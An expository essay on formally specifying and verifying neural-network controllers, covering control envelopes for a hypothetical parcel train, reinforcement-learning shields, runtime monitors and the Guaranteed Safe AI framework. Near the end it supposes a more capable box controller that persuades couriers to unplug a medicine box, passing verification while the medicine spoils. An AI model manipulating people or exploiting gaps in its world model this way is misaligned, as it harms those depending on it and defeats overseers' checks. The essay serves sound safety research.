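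How to specify such networks is itself a research question, and is the subject of *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* by Seshia, Desai and colleagues. A common form of specification, which *SpecRepair* (2021) uses, requires every input in a given set to produce an output in a set of permitted outputs. This suits collision avoidance, where the inputs are distances and speeds that an engineer can reason about. For photos, the input set is often a small region around one labeled example, and the property is robustness, meaning that slight changes to the photo must not change the network's answer.

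A network that had that property for all photos would have to give every photo the same answer. One can turn a photo of a crushed parcel into a photo of an intact one through a long series of changes, each too small to see. If none of these changes may alter the answer, the network must give both photos the same answer. This is why *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* says that such robustness properties make no sense for classifiers over the whole input domain.

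The network that calls every parcel intact, like the program that always refuses, passes every robustness check but has no skill. Partial specifications of this kind can expose a bad network, but the company needs labeled photos to tell a good network from one that always gives the same answer. It can then prove that the network is correct on those photos and estimate statistically how often it is correct on others.

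### Learned predicates inside a specification

If nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels, a second network can take the place of the definition. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls such a network a specification network. In its example, a network f receives pictures from a car's front camera and outputs "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate". Let g be a specification network that detects stop signs. One can then require that, for every picture x,

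if g(x) = stop sign, then f(x) = decelerate.

Both networks are fixed mathematical functions, so a verifier can try to prove this as it would any other property. The requirement is also independent of f, so it meets the condition in the skeptic's first premise.

The proof establishes only a relation between f and g. The specification allows f to accelerate when g misses a stop sign, and requires it to brake when g mistakes a billboard for one. If developers trained both networks on the same pictures, the two may well make the same mistakes, and the proof would not reveal it. Choosing the fastest of many candidates that pass could make matters worse, since a candidate gains speed by driving on wherever g detects no sign.

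Moving trust from f to g can still be worthwhile. A stop-sign detector has a narrower task than a driving network, so outsiders can test it more thoroughly, and many manufacturers can use the same one. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* suggests that regulators, or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV, might provide reference networks.

Replacing g changes the specification for everyone. The new specification refines the old one if the new detector reports a sign in every picture where the old one did. A higher average score does not ensure this. If only the old detector caught the sign in a picture, f may now accelerate in that picture. Such negative flips in an updated predicate leave gaps in every specification that uses it. Correcting the mistake about the billboard also loosens the specification, though few people would object.

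The same issue arises for AI agents, which act through other software on a user's behalf. *Agents as Software* (2026) proposes specifications for agents that may include predicates in natural language. A rule such as "never send a rude message" then needs something to judge rudeness, probably another language model. Amit and colleagues avoid this problem by writing the verifier by hand. They contrast this with debate and similar schemes, in which the judge may be a trained model and so have no proof of soundness.

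### Specifications drafted from a user's request

A language model can also write the specification instead of being part of it, which produces a fixed formula that a person can read and test. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls for research on turning informal requests into formal specifications, which may range from a few test cases to complete contracts. Much software lacks a specification because nobody took the time to write one, and for such software the skeptic's second premise describes work that language models may reduce.

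The request "remove duplicates" is hard to specify because it is ambiguous. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user expects 1, 2, 3, 4, while another wants every repeated number gone, which leaves 1, 3, 4. Either reading is easy to formalize, but, as Lahiri notes, only the user can judge whether a specification is right.

Test cases can stand in for the user to some extent. Lahiri checks that a specification accepts the known correct output for each test input, then changes the output and checks that the specification rejects it. GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the elements common to two lists, and expert reviewers labeled it "strong". It requires every element of the result to appear in both lists, without repeats. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], it accepts the correct result, [2, 3], but it also accepts the empty list, so a program that always returns the empty list would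 pass verification.

This accidentally repeats the refusal problem. The corrected specification requires that an element be in the result if and only if it is in both lists. It can demand a full answer here because a simple loop can find one.

When tests don't settle what a program should do, a tool has to ask the user, and it should ask about cases that matter. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri and others built, has a language model write several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. For example, it might ask whether the common elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] are [2, 2]. If the user says no, the result should not contain repeats, and TiCoder drops the candidates that keep them. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgments about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

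Most of these results concern short, self-contained functions, and Lahiri lists the meaning of a postcondition for a machine-learning pipeline as an open problem. For the parcel photos, asking the user about disputed cases would yield more photos labeled "damaged" or "intact". These would be useful, but they are the same kind of information the company used to train the network.

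## Safety envelopes with free optimization inside

It is hard to write down what makes a good train driver, but some things a driver must never do are easy to state, such as running past the point where the train has to stop. In such cases, engineers can prove that the system is safe without specifying the driver's skill.

A control envelope is a rule that gives, for each state, the set of actions a controller may take while safety stays provable. Engineers compute the envelope from a model of the system's physics. Any controller, including a neural network, may then choose freely among the permitted actions, for example to save time or energy. The safety proof covers every permitted action, so the network needs no separate proof.

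### When a train may accelerate

Suppose the courier company runs an automatic parcel train. The railway's control center clears the train up to a point on the track. The train must not pass that point, because another train may be standing beyond it. The train's controller can brake, which lowers the speed by b every second, or accelerate, which raises it by A every second. At most T seconds pass between its decisions.

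Let v be the speed, d the distance left, and b the constant braking rate. Braking to a stop takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the train covers v²/(2b). We call a state stoppable if d ≥ v²/(2b), because the train can then still stop in time.

If the controller accelerates for the full T seconds, the train covers Tv + AT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + AT. From there it needs another (v + AT)²/(2b) to stop. Accelerating is therefore safe if

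d ≥ Tv + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b).

Multiplying out the square and collecting terms gives

d ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv).

For v = 20 m/s, b = 2, A = 1 and T = 1, the train needs 100 + 1.5·20.5 = 130.75 m. Of this, 100 m is the braking distance at the current speed. The train covers another 20.5 m while it accelerates, and its higher speed then adds 10.25 m to the braking distance.

The envelope always permits braking, and it permits accelerating when the inequality holds. Suppose the train starts in a stoppable state. While it brakes, d and v²/(2b) fall at the same rate, so the state stays stoppable. If it accelerates, the inequality ensures that the state is still stoppable at the next decision. By induction, the train can stop in time at every decision, so it never passes the end of its clearance.

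A badly trained network might always try to accelerate. At 20 m/s with 131 m left, the envelope permits this. One second later the train is doing 21 m/s with 110.5 m left, and accelerating for another second before braking to a stop would take 142.5 m. From then on the envelope permits only braking, and the train stops 25 cm before the end. A better network might start braking much earlier to protect the parcels. Both are safe because the envelope permits acceleration only when the train can still stop in the distance left.

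### From a helper to an opponent

To compute the envelope, engineers ask whether some choice keeps the train safe. At this stage the choice is angelic:

a := A ⊔ a := −b,

where a is the acceleration. From any stoppable state, a helper can keep the train safe forever, if only by braking every time. But the company has no reason to trust a neural network to act as that helper. The envelope therefore attaches a condition to accelerating and gives the choice to an opponent:

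(Far → a := A) ⊓ a := −b.

Far stands for the inequality above, and the arrow means that the opponent may pick the first option only when Far holds. The induction showed that the train is safe whatever the opponent picks. Any controller that stays inside the envelope only resolves this demonic choice, so it refines the envelope. By monotonicity, the train with that controller is also safe.

The envelope preserves only the safety guarantee engineers computed it for, and it doesn't refine the helper's program. A helper can make the train speed up or slow down, depending on what the user wants, but the envelope guarantees neither.

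In *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) study games between a controller, called Angel, and its environment, called Demon. They let Demon make all of Angel's choices, provided he follows the envelope, so he in effect plays both the environment and an unreliable controller. They prove that Angel's goal still holds.

### Computing the largest envelope

An envelope that permits only braking is safe, but the parcels would never arrive. Engineers therefore want the envelope to be as permissive as possible. If safety means that something must never happen, there is a single most permissive envelope. Two safe envelopes can be combined by permitting, in each state, whatever either of them permits there. After any permitted action, the system is in a state that at least one of the two covers, so it remains safe and again has a permitted action. Combining all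 safe envelopes in this way gives the most permissive one.

*CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that computes such envelopes. An engineer supplies the possible actions, the differential equations for the motion and the safety condition. The tool then finds the states from which the controller can keep the system safe, and the condition under which each action leads only to those states. For the train, these are the stoppable states and the inequality for accelerating.

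The controller's winning region is the set of states from which it has a strategy that always keeps the system safe. This region is hard to compute directly because the game has no last round. CESAR instead restricts the controller to fewer strategies, which makes the game easier to solve. The resulting region always lies within the true winning region but may be smaller. The simplest restriction is to make the controller pick one action and keep to it forever. For the train, braking forever gives the correct region, because no other strategy can keep the train safe from a state where braking can't.

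Other problems need a change of action. In one example, a robot moves at a fixed speed V through a corridor with a corner and can go only left or down. In the vertical part, going down forever is safe. In the horizontal part, the robot has to go left first and turn down at the corner. This works only if it can't pass the corner between two decisions, so VT must be less than the corridor's width. CESAR repeats the calculation, allowing one more change of action each time, until it reaches a set limit or the region stops growing.

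One can check that an envelope is the largest possible by solving the game from the environment's side. If the environment can force an accident from every state outside the envelope, no state can be added.

Kabra and colleagues tested CESAR on eight problems. It found an envelope for each in 14 to 49 seconds on a laptop, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X confirmed that all eight were safe. The researchers checked by hand that six were also the largest possible. The other two involved equations of motion that CESAR could not solve exactly, including those for a parachutist who must stay below a maximum speed. The algebra is the main obstacle to larger problems, because the computation needed for one of its steps can grow doubly exponentially.

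### Subvalue maps

CESAR handles only problems in which the controller picks an action, the system moves for at most T seconds, and the cycle repeats. The 2026 method by the same researchers also handles games in which the two sides choose in other orders, and it can require the controller to reach a target as well as avoid accidents.

The method represents an envelope as a subvalue map. For each point in the game, the map gives a condition under which the controller can still win from there. The controller may make a move only if the condition at the next point will hold.

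In their introductory example, the controller has to keep a position x above 0. In each round it can either add a fixed number a to the velocity v any number of times, including zero, or lower v by 1 and choose a new a. The opponent then lets x change at the rate v for as long as he wants. He can push x down to 0 exactly when v is negative, so the controller must leave v at 0 or above. It can do this with the first option if v ≥ 0, or if a > 0, because adding a often enough will make v positive. The second option is safe only if v ≥ 1.

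Now suppose an engineer forbids the first option entirely. The map still never permits a losing move, but when v is 0 it permits no move. Kabra and colleagues exclude such dead ends by requiring an inductive subvalue map, which ensures that a controller that follows the map can win by continuing to follow it.

A state with no permitted action corresponds to a miracle in the refinement calculus, because no real controller can obey the envelope there. CESAR excludes such states too, by requiring at least one permitted action in every state of the region.

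Another problem is that a robot can stay inside the envelope and never reach its target. If it may circle as often as it likes before heading there, it can circle forever without making a forbidden move. The 2026 paper therefore guarantees that a controller inside the envelope will not lose, and it counts only finite ways of settling the choices as solutions.

The researchers prove that a most permissive map always exists, but its conditions are statements about who can win a game, and no algorithm can evaluate all such statements. Their tool therefore builds maps from polynomial inequalities, which a computer can check quickly at runtime, although the resulting map sometimes permits less than it could.

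It solved five new problems:

| Problem | What the controller has to do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Choose the moment to start braking | 23 s |
| Endless track | Keep switching direction at the right moments, forever | 233 s |
| Surgical robot | Dampen the surgeon's force so the tool stays within set planes | 168 s |
| Highway driving | Keep a safe distance from a car that may brake suddenly | 91 s |
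| Mobile robot | Reach a target and avoid unsafe situations | 21 s |

Neither CESAR nor NYCS, another tool, could solve any of them. On the eight older problems, the new tool took about as long as CESAR. But on 25 problems in which a quadcopter had to reach a landing zone between obstacles, the new tool solved 17 and ran out of time on the rest, while NYCS solved all 25. NYCS needs a number for every quantity, such as the strength of the brakes, whereas the other two tools can leave b, A and T as symbols, so a single formula covers every train.

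### Run-time monitors and shields

An envelope protects the system only if something enforces it. At every decision, the network outputs an action, and a small program called a monitor checks whether the envelope permits it. If it does, the system carries out the action; otherwise, a fallback controller takes over for that decision. For the train, the monitor evaluates one inequality and the fallback controller brakes. The controller should also brake if the network crashes or doesn't produce an action in time.

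This resembles the program that checks a network's answers and returns "refuse" if the check fails. That program can leave things as they are by refusing, but a train keeps moving when it receives no command, so the fallback controller needs a safe action in every state where the network might fail. The envelope ensures this by permitting only actions that lead to states where the fallback controller has a safe action.

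In reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error to collect reward, researchers call the monitor and its fallback a shield. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues presented the idea in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). A shield can also protect a system during training, when the controller tries many bad actions. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) explains that developers can use any learning algorithm with a shield, because it works on the actions from outside.

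A shield can replace a forbidden action after the controller has chosen it, or it can give the controller a list of permitted actions beforehand. The effect on reward depends on the replacement. A fixed fallback such as full braking may differ greatly from the controller's choice. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead selects the permitted action that the controller rates highest, so it changes nothing if the controller's first choice is permitted.

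*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the model automatically for small grid worlds and computes the shield once, before training. In one world, the controller has to cross slippery ground next to lava. In another, an adversary chases it, and the shield assumes that the adversary makes the best possible moves. Training can then focus on the task, and the controller doesn't have to learn by trial and error how to avoid being caught. But developers can't safely remove the shield after training, because the controller may never have learned to stay out of danger.

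The early shields relied on a complete model. When developers have to learn the model from data, they may need to try an action to find out whether it is safe, but the shield blocks the action until they know. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* updates its shield as new data arrive and has to explore beyond the actions the shield currently permits, which gives up some safety to gain information. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* uses one set of data to enlarge the region treated as safe and a separate set to certify the result, so that no region is judged by the same data used to choose it.

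### When a small risk is acceptable

Early shields blocked every action that had a nonzero probability of leading to an accident. If the parcel train's brakes failed once in a million stops, such a shield would block every departure. For most real systems, developers have to accept a small probability of harm, and the argument for a single largest envelope then no longer holds.

One popular kind of shield blocks an action only if it raises the risk by more than a set amount, but the permitted risks can add up. Suppose a delivery company accepts a 10% chance of damaging a parcel on each trip, and its shield permits any action with a risk of at most 6%. If the controller takes two actions with a 6% risk each on one trip, the chance of damage is 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6%. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that rules of this kind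 do not guarantee any safety limit. To stay within the limit, a shield may have to account for the controller's earlier actions.

Even a shield with a perfect memory can't be both safe and as permissive as one would like. Heck and colleagues prove this with a small example, which can be restated in terms of the train. A coin toss sends the train onto a north or a south branch. On each branch the controller can drive carefully, which causes no damage, or recklessly, which is certain to cause damage. The probability of damage must not exceed 50%.

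A controller that is reckless on only one branch, whether north or south, stays within the limit. An ideal shield would not interfere with such a controller, so it would have to permit reckless driving on each branch. But then it would also permit a controller that is reckless on both, which causes damage every time. The shield observes only the branch the train takes, but whether it should permit reckless driving there depends on what the controller would have done on the other branch.

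The two acceptable controllers correspond to two safe envelopes whose combination is unsafe. Under strict safety, the next state alone shows whether an action was acceptable, but a limit on the probability of an unsafe outcome applies to all possible runs together, so someone has to decide which branch gets the risk. Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it is safe and allowing any further controller would break the limit. There are usually many saturated shields.

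They also tested simpler compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the runs it doesn't observe, and in practice it permitted the same actions as the strict early shields. An optimistic shield assumes the best and blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its safety guarantee is weaker. Their most promising method starts with a safe shield and gradually permits more actions as it records what the controller tries to do. It stays safe throughout and becomes significantly more permissive than the alternatives, though it may need a very large record to do so.

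### Wrong physics and cautious physics

The parcel train's guarantee depends on the brakes slowing it by at least 2 m/s every second. Suppose wet rails reduce this to 1.6 m/s. At 20 m/s with 130.75 m left, the monitor still permits one more second of acceleration. After that second, the train needs about 138 m to stop but has only 110.25 m, so it passes the end of its clearance at about 9 m/s. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply here because its assumption about the brakes is false.

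A learned controller can make such errors more dangerous. If developers reward it for speed, it may learn to brake as late as the envelope permits. When it brakes that late, even a small error in the model can cause an accident. A cautious driver who brakes earlier would often stop in time despite the same error.

Engineers can address this by assuming weak brakes. With b = 1, a train traveling at 20 m/s needs 241 m of clear track ahead to accelerate safely, up from 130.75 m. This allows for wet rails, but on dry days the train must brake much earlier than necessary. If engineers make every assumption this cautious, the envelope may leave the network hardly anything to optimize.

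*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this drawback with an envelope that becomes more permissive as the system learns about its surroundings. In one example, the train's actual acceleration is θ·u + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. If full braking means u = −2, the guaranteed braking rate is twice the lowest possible θ, minus the highest possible φ. Suppose the company at first knows only that θ is at least 0.6 and φ at most 0.2. The guaranteed rate is then 1.0 m/s², and the train needs 200 m to stop from 20 m/s. If measurements narrow the bounds to 0.95 and 0.1, the rate rises to 1.8 m/s² and the distance falls to about 111 m. A single proof, done in advance, covers all values of the bounds.

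Measurements are noisy, so a bound may be wrong. The shield therefore starts with a risk budget, such as a one-in-a-million chance of an accident over the system's lifetime. Each new bound uses part of the budget, and once the budget is gone, the bounds stay as they are. The controller may decide how to allocate the budget and can learn to do this well. But it must choose which measurements to combine before seeing their values, and it can't use a measurement twice. Otherwise it could pick the readings that happened to make the brakes look strong.

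The method also handles quantities that vary from place to place. In another example, the slope of the track is unknown, but engineers assume that its effect can change only by a limited amount per meter. A measurement then bounds the slope nearby, and the bound loosens as the train moves away.

All this helps only with uncertainty that the model includes. The guarantee from Feng and colleagues holds only if the real environment conforms to the model for some values of the unknowns. If the brakes fade as they heat up, for example, the relation between command and acceleration changes during the trip, so fixed values of θ and φ can't describe it.

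A system can also start outside the envelope or end up there because of an unexpected disturbance. At 20 m/s with 90 m left, the parcel train can't stop in time whatever the controller does. The fallback controller should still brake, since this reduces the speed at the end of the clearance to about 6 m/s. The safety proof doesn't cover such states, so the decision to brake rests on common sense about accidents.

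### Harm from permitted actions

Even when the physical model is correct, an envelope excludes only the harm that its safety condition describes. The parcel train's condition concerns only one point on the track. A controller that never leaves the station satisfies it, and so does one that drives through a crowded platform at full speed. A sequence of permitted actions may also cause harm even if each action is harmless on its own.

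Suppose the train has a long clear track ahead and the network keeps its speed near 20 m/s. Each second, the network must either accelerate by 1 m/s or brake by 2 m/s, so it alternates two seconds of acceleration with one second of braking. If every second of braking heats the brakes by 5 degrees and we ignore cooling, they go from 20 to 300 degrees in 56 repetitions, or less than three minutes. If the brakes fail above 300 degrees, they are no longer reliable, even though the monitor never had to intervene.

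Checking each action separately against a temperature limit would come too late, because a train with brakes at 299 degrees still has to stop. Engineers have to add the temperature h to the model and compute the envelope again. Stopping from speed v takes v/b seconds and heats the brakes by 5v/b degrees, so a state is now safe only if it is stoppable and

h + 5v/b ≤ 300.

While the train brakes, its brake temperature h rises as fast as 5v/b falls, so braking preserves the condition h + 5v/b ≤ 300. To accelerate for T seconds, the train needs enough clear track and must also satisfy h + 5(v + AT)/b ≤ 300. At 20 m/s, it may therefore accelerate only if its brakes are at 247.5 degrees or below, however much clear track lies ahead.

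## Guaranteed safe AI read as a refinement problem

For the parcel train, engineers needed a model of its motion, a condition it must never break and a proof connecting the two. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose the same three parts for AI systems in general, including future ones that are more intelligent than people:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
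- The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

The guarantee may be a proof that harm never occurs or a proven upper limit on its probability. Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. But whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on what happens after the person reads it.

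Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges evaluate the system |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models people have made | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties |
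| 4 | Models verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic at the top level, with neural networks for some concepts |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that an AI writes and people audit |
| 6 | – | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts |

A level 5 world model allows the world to respond to any action in any way, so a proof can cover only what the system itself does. The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. Ordinary testing is near the bottom, and strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier tracks how much of the state space it has not covered.

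The proposed applications differ greatly in difficulty. One is an AI that translates programs from C into Rust. The translation must be equivalent to the original and free of certain security flaws, and engineers can state both requirements formally. Another is a medical agent that must make precise diagnoses and recommend effective treatments. Nobody has stated that goal formally, and the world model would have to describe the human body.

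### The framework in refinement terms

The world model assigns to each state and action a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Programs that combine demonic and probabilistic choice have the same structure, so we can treat the world model as a program W. Let Run(A, W) be the program that runs for a fixed number of steps, where in each step the AI system A chooses an action and W responds.

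Let Safe(p) be the version of S(p) that requires a run to be harmless with probability at least p. The guarantee is then

Safe(p) ⊑ Run(A, W).

The verifier must show that a harmless run has probability at least p from every permitted starting state, however the opponent resolves the choices in W. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) calls for a guarantee of this kind, with an upper bound on the probability of an unsafe run that holds for an infinite family of starting conditions.

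To carry the guarantee over to reality, let World stand for the system's actual surroundings, as if they were a program too. If W ⊑ World, monotonicity and transitivity give

Safe(p) ⊑ Run(A, W) ⊑ Run(A, World).

The first relation is a theorem that a computer can check. The second holds if nothing happens in the real surroundings that the world model rules out. Nobody can prove this, because World is not a formal object, so the company has to support it with measurements and scientific knowledge. Under the framework's definition of guaranteed safety, the world model should likewise cover every relevant future effect and, where feasible, allow for more than will actually happen.

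Some safety requirements compare two runs, as noninterference does. In Dalrymple's example, the specification allows a probability of at most one in 10,000 that someone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. To prove that this limit holds, a verifier can simulate both cases side by side with the same chance events.

In effect, the specification counts negative flips against a baseline in which the AI does nothing. Suppose an AI that controls a power grid prevents a blackout that would have killed ten people, but its intervention causes an accident that kills someone else. The specification counts this run as unsafe, even though the AI saved a net nine lives.

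### Human behavior as demonic choice

Many world models have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both interpretable and highly accurate, since such a model would be as intelligent as a person. They suggest listing the behaviors a person might show and requiring the verifier to check the specification for each of them, which is demonic choice in refinement calculus terms.

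The courier company's cooled medicine box shows how this works. Suppose an AI controller chooses a number a once a minute, with lower values for stronger cooling, and opening the lid adds 1 degree. The temperature x then changes by

x := 0.5·x + a ⊓ x := 0.5·x + a + 1,

where the courier's decision about the lid is the open choice. The medicine must stay at or below 8 degrees. If the controller never sets a above 3, a box that starts at 8 degrees or below stays there, because 0.5·8 + 3 + 1 = 8. The proof does not depend on how often couriers open the lid or why.

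In return, the box is colder than necessary whenever the lid stays closed. The company still has to decide which courier actions to include in the model. If the model includes unplugging the box, the proof fails because no controller can then keep the medicine cool. The proof succeeds if the model leaves this out, but it doesn't cover a courier who unplugs the box.

### Sound abstraction as simulation

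A model of the box that tracked every molecule would be useless in practice, so engineers need a simpler one that is still safe to rely on. Level 4 requires a proof that the simple model is a sound abstraction of a more detailed one.

Leaving probabilities aside, sound abstraction is the third condition of backward simulation, so the abstract model needs a matching step for every step the detailed model can take. Dalrymple and colleagues mention "reverse simulation" as another name for it. If every detailed state corresponds to exactly one abstract state, forward simulation requires the same.

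Suppose the abstract model of the medicine box records only the temperature, rounded up to a whole degree, and the controller always sets a to 3. A box at 8 in the abstract model is really above 7 and at most 8 degrees. A minute later it is above 6.5 and at most 7 if the lid stayed closed, and above 7.5 and at most 8 if the courier opened it. The abstract model therefore has to allow steps from 8 to both 7 and 8. From 7, the same calculation gives 7 or 8. No whole number up to 8 leads to 9, so the box never gets too warm in the abstract model, and by simulation it never does in the detailed one either. An abstract model without the lid would be simpler but unsound, because it would allow only the step to 7.

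Simulations can form a chain, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules, molecules as atoms and atoms as elementary particles. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the computation required to be immense. Even the seL4 proof extended only down to C code and assumed the hardware was correct.

### Specifications that can be fully satisfied

In this framework, a reward function can serve as a specification only if the reward has an upper limit, because a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely and then have no further pressure to optimize. A controller that keeps the medicine at or below 8 degrees for the whole trip has fully met its specification. Taking over the cooling units of other boxes would not satisfy it any better.

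An upper limit alone doesn't achieve this. Suppose the box stays cool with probability 1 − 0.1ᵏ if it has k backup batteries. This probability never exceeds 1, but every extra battery raises it, so a controller that maximizes it will keep adding batteries. Four batteries are enough to satisfy the specification Safe(0.9999). The formal definition of guaranteed safe AI uses such a threshold, because it only requires the verifier's result to lie in a permitted range.

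A threshold removes only the pressure that comes from the safety specification. If the company also rewards the controller for saving energy, the controller will keep looking for savings among the actions the specification permits.

### How model errors accumulate

A world model is never certain to be right. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system proven to satisfy its specification for n steps relative to the model then satisfies it in reality with probability at least

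(1 − ε)ⁿ,

as Dalrymple and colleagues note. The table gives this lower bound for several values.

| Steps | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

At one step a minute, 1,000 steps take less than 17 hours, so a model that is 99.9% reliable at each step supports a guarantee of only 37% for one day's deliveries. The true probability may be much higher, because many errors are harmless. For example, the medicine is still safe if opening the lid adds 0.9 degrees when the model predicts 1.

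The formula also requires ε to bound the risk at each step, given that the model has been right at every earlier step. An average error rate is not enough, just as the trip classifier's average accuracy could not be multiplied across trips.

A world model that allows more outcomes is wrong less often, so demonic choice can reduce ε. Another suggestion in the framework is to deploy a system for a limited time and let it continue only if it passes verification again. Each deployment of 100 steps then has a lower bound of about 90%. But the bound for ten such deployments together, or 1,000 steps, is still 37% unless the company uses what it observes to correct the model between deployments. Run-time monitors can help by detecting when the world departs from the model, provided a backup controller can still bring the system to a safe state.

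### Replacing the system with a more capable one

The guarantee applies to one system, so a replacement needs a new proof, but the company can keep Safe(p) and W, as it kept S in the acceptance rule. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that approving later systems will therefore take less work. Developers would develop good specifications and verification methods once, whereas they have to repeat a full set of tests for every new system.

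If the new proof succeeds, the theorem is as strong as before, however capable the new system is. But W ⊑ World may fail for the new system even if it seemed to hold for the old one.

Suppose the controller of the medicine box can also send messages to the courier. In the world model W, couriers may open the lid but never unplug the box, because no courier has ever unplugged it. The old controller sent only delivery times. The new one, trained to save energy, has learned to send a message that persuades couriers to unplug the box between stops. The new controller passes verification because no message has this effect in W, but the medicine spoils.

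The evidence for the world model came from situations that the old system created. A more capable system may create others, in which an estimate of ε based on past trips no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues say that one should assume such shifts, because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. They also say that a specification based on a measurable proxy for harm may track real harm well in normal use but stop doing so once a system optimizes against it. A stronger optimizer may need a more accurate specification.

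The company therefore has to review both the world model and the proof with every replacement. The review is easier if the system can affect the world in only a few ways. If the medicine box's controller can output only a number between 0 and 3, engineers can check the effect of every possible output, and a more intelligent controller can't produce any others. Engineers can't check the effect of every possible output of a system that writes free text to people.

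### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claims

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who later co-wrote the framework paper with Dalrymple, went further in *Provably safe systems* (2023). The subtitle calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. They argue that even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible, so people could control it with proven constraints. The argument rests on four premises:

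1. Known physics is accurate enough to support proofs about real devices.
2. Engineers can build devices with proven properties, from chips and sensors upward, that reveal any tampering.
3. AI will find the necessary proofs, and people can check them cheaply.
4. No other approach can guarantee control.

Andrew Dickson disputes the first and third premises in particular in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024).

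Dickson objects that a proof concerns symbols, while the threats people worry about arise in physical systems too complex to model. Even with perfect physical laws, modeling them would require detailed data about the starting state, which nobody can collect for a human body, let alone a society. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the best current theories appear to be completely accurate in some domains. The specification can then require the system to stay within those domains.

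Sound abstraction also answers part of the objection about data. The proof for the medicine box needs only the fact that the temperature starts at 8 degrees or below, not the position of every molecule, because a rough description of the box is enough to rule out overheating. But a rough description of a patient, such as "healthy adult", also covers people who would have a rare fatal reaction to a drug, so no dose is provably harmless. Dickson's objection is therefore still strong for bodies and societies, where many of the most feared harms would occur, although it is weak for boxes and trains.

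The framework paper also replies that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if this is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This doesn't follow. An attacker needs to find only one plan that works and can choose one whose steps are easy to predict, which is an angelic choice. A verifier has to cover every plan the system might carry out, including those whose effects are hard to predict.

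**Devices with proven properties.** Tegmark and Omohundro start with hardware because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of chips. They propose sensors that erase their secret keys when tampered with, AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time, and DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

There is good evidence that verified components can withstand attack. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan from May 2026, cites HACMS, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA. Expert teams made sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter, and the program's verified components, including the seL4 kernel, held up. But Ammann also lists as unsolved the problem of giving people who did not produce a proof good reason to trust that it applies to the system in front of them. The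 specification can also have gaps. For example, a synthesizer proven never to make any sequence on a list may still make the two halves of a listed sequence, which a customer can join.

Finding a proof, which is the AI's task, is far harder than checking one, and a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. Recent results count against Dickson's doubt that AI would make much difference to formal verification in time, at least in mathematics and software. For example, OpenAI used Lean to verify a 166-page paper in 17 hours.

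Proofs about large neural networks are harder, because the verifier has to reason about billions of learned weights. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose networks, since engineers have long questioned how practical these methods are even for modest software. Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid the problem by replacing networks with ordinary verified code, which an AI could write or extract from a trained network. This works only if the network's skills can be expressed in a form that a verifier can handle, and for most learned skills nobody knows whether they can.

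The fourth premise, that this approach is the only path, is the weakest. The framework paper describes another path, which is to extract an interpretable policy from a network and prove it safe directly, without a separate world model. The paper's chess example suggests that this may be harder, because the rules of chess are simpler than any strategy for playing it well. The paper also recommends many layers of protection, including ordinary tests.

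Other industries became safe without such guarantees. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, according to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade without a machine-checked proof for each bridge. Feakins and colleagues make a related point that aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, not merely because they don't crash in tests. They criticize the practice of waiting until an AI system is about to be released to argue that it is safe, and they don't discuss guaranteed safe AI. But their point applies to proofs too, since a proof completed before release doesn't cover later changes in the world.

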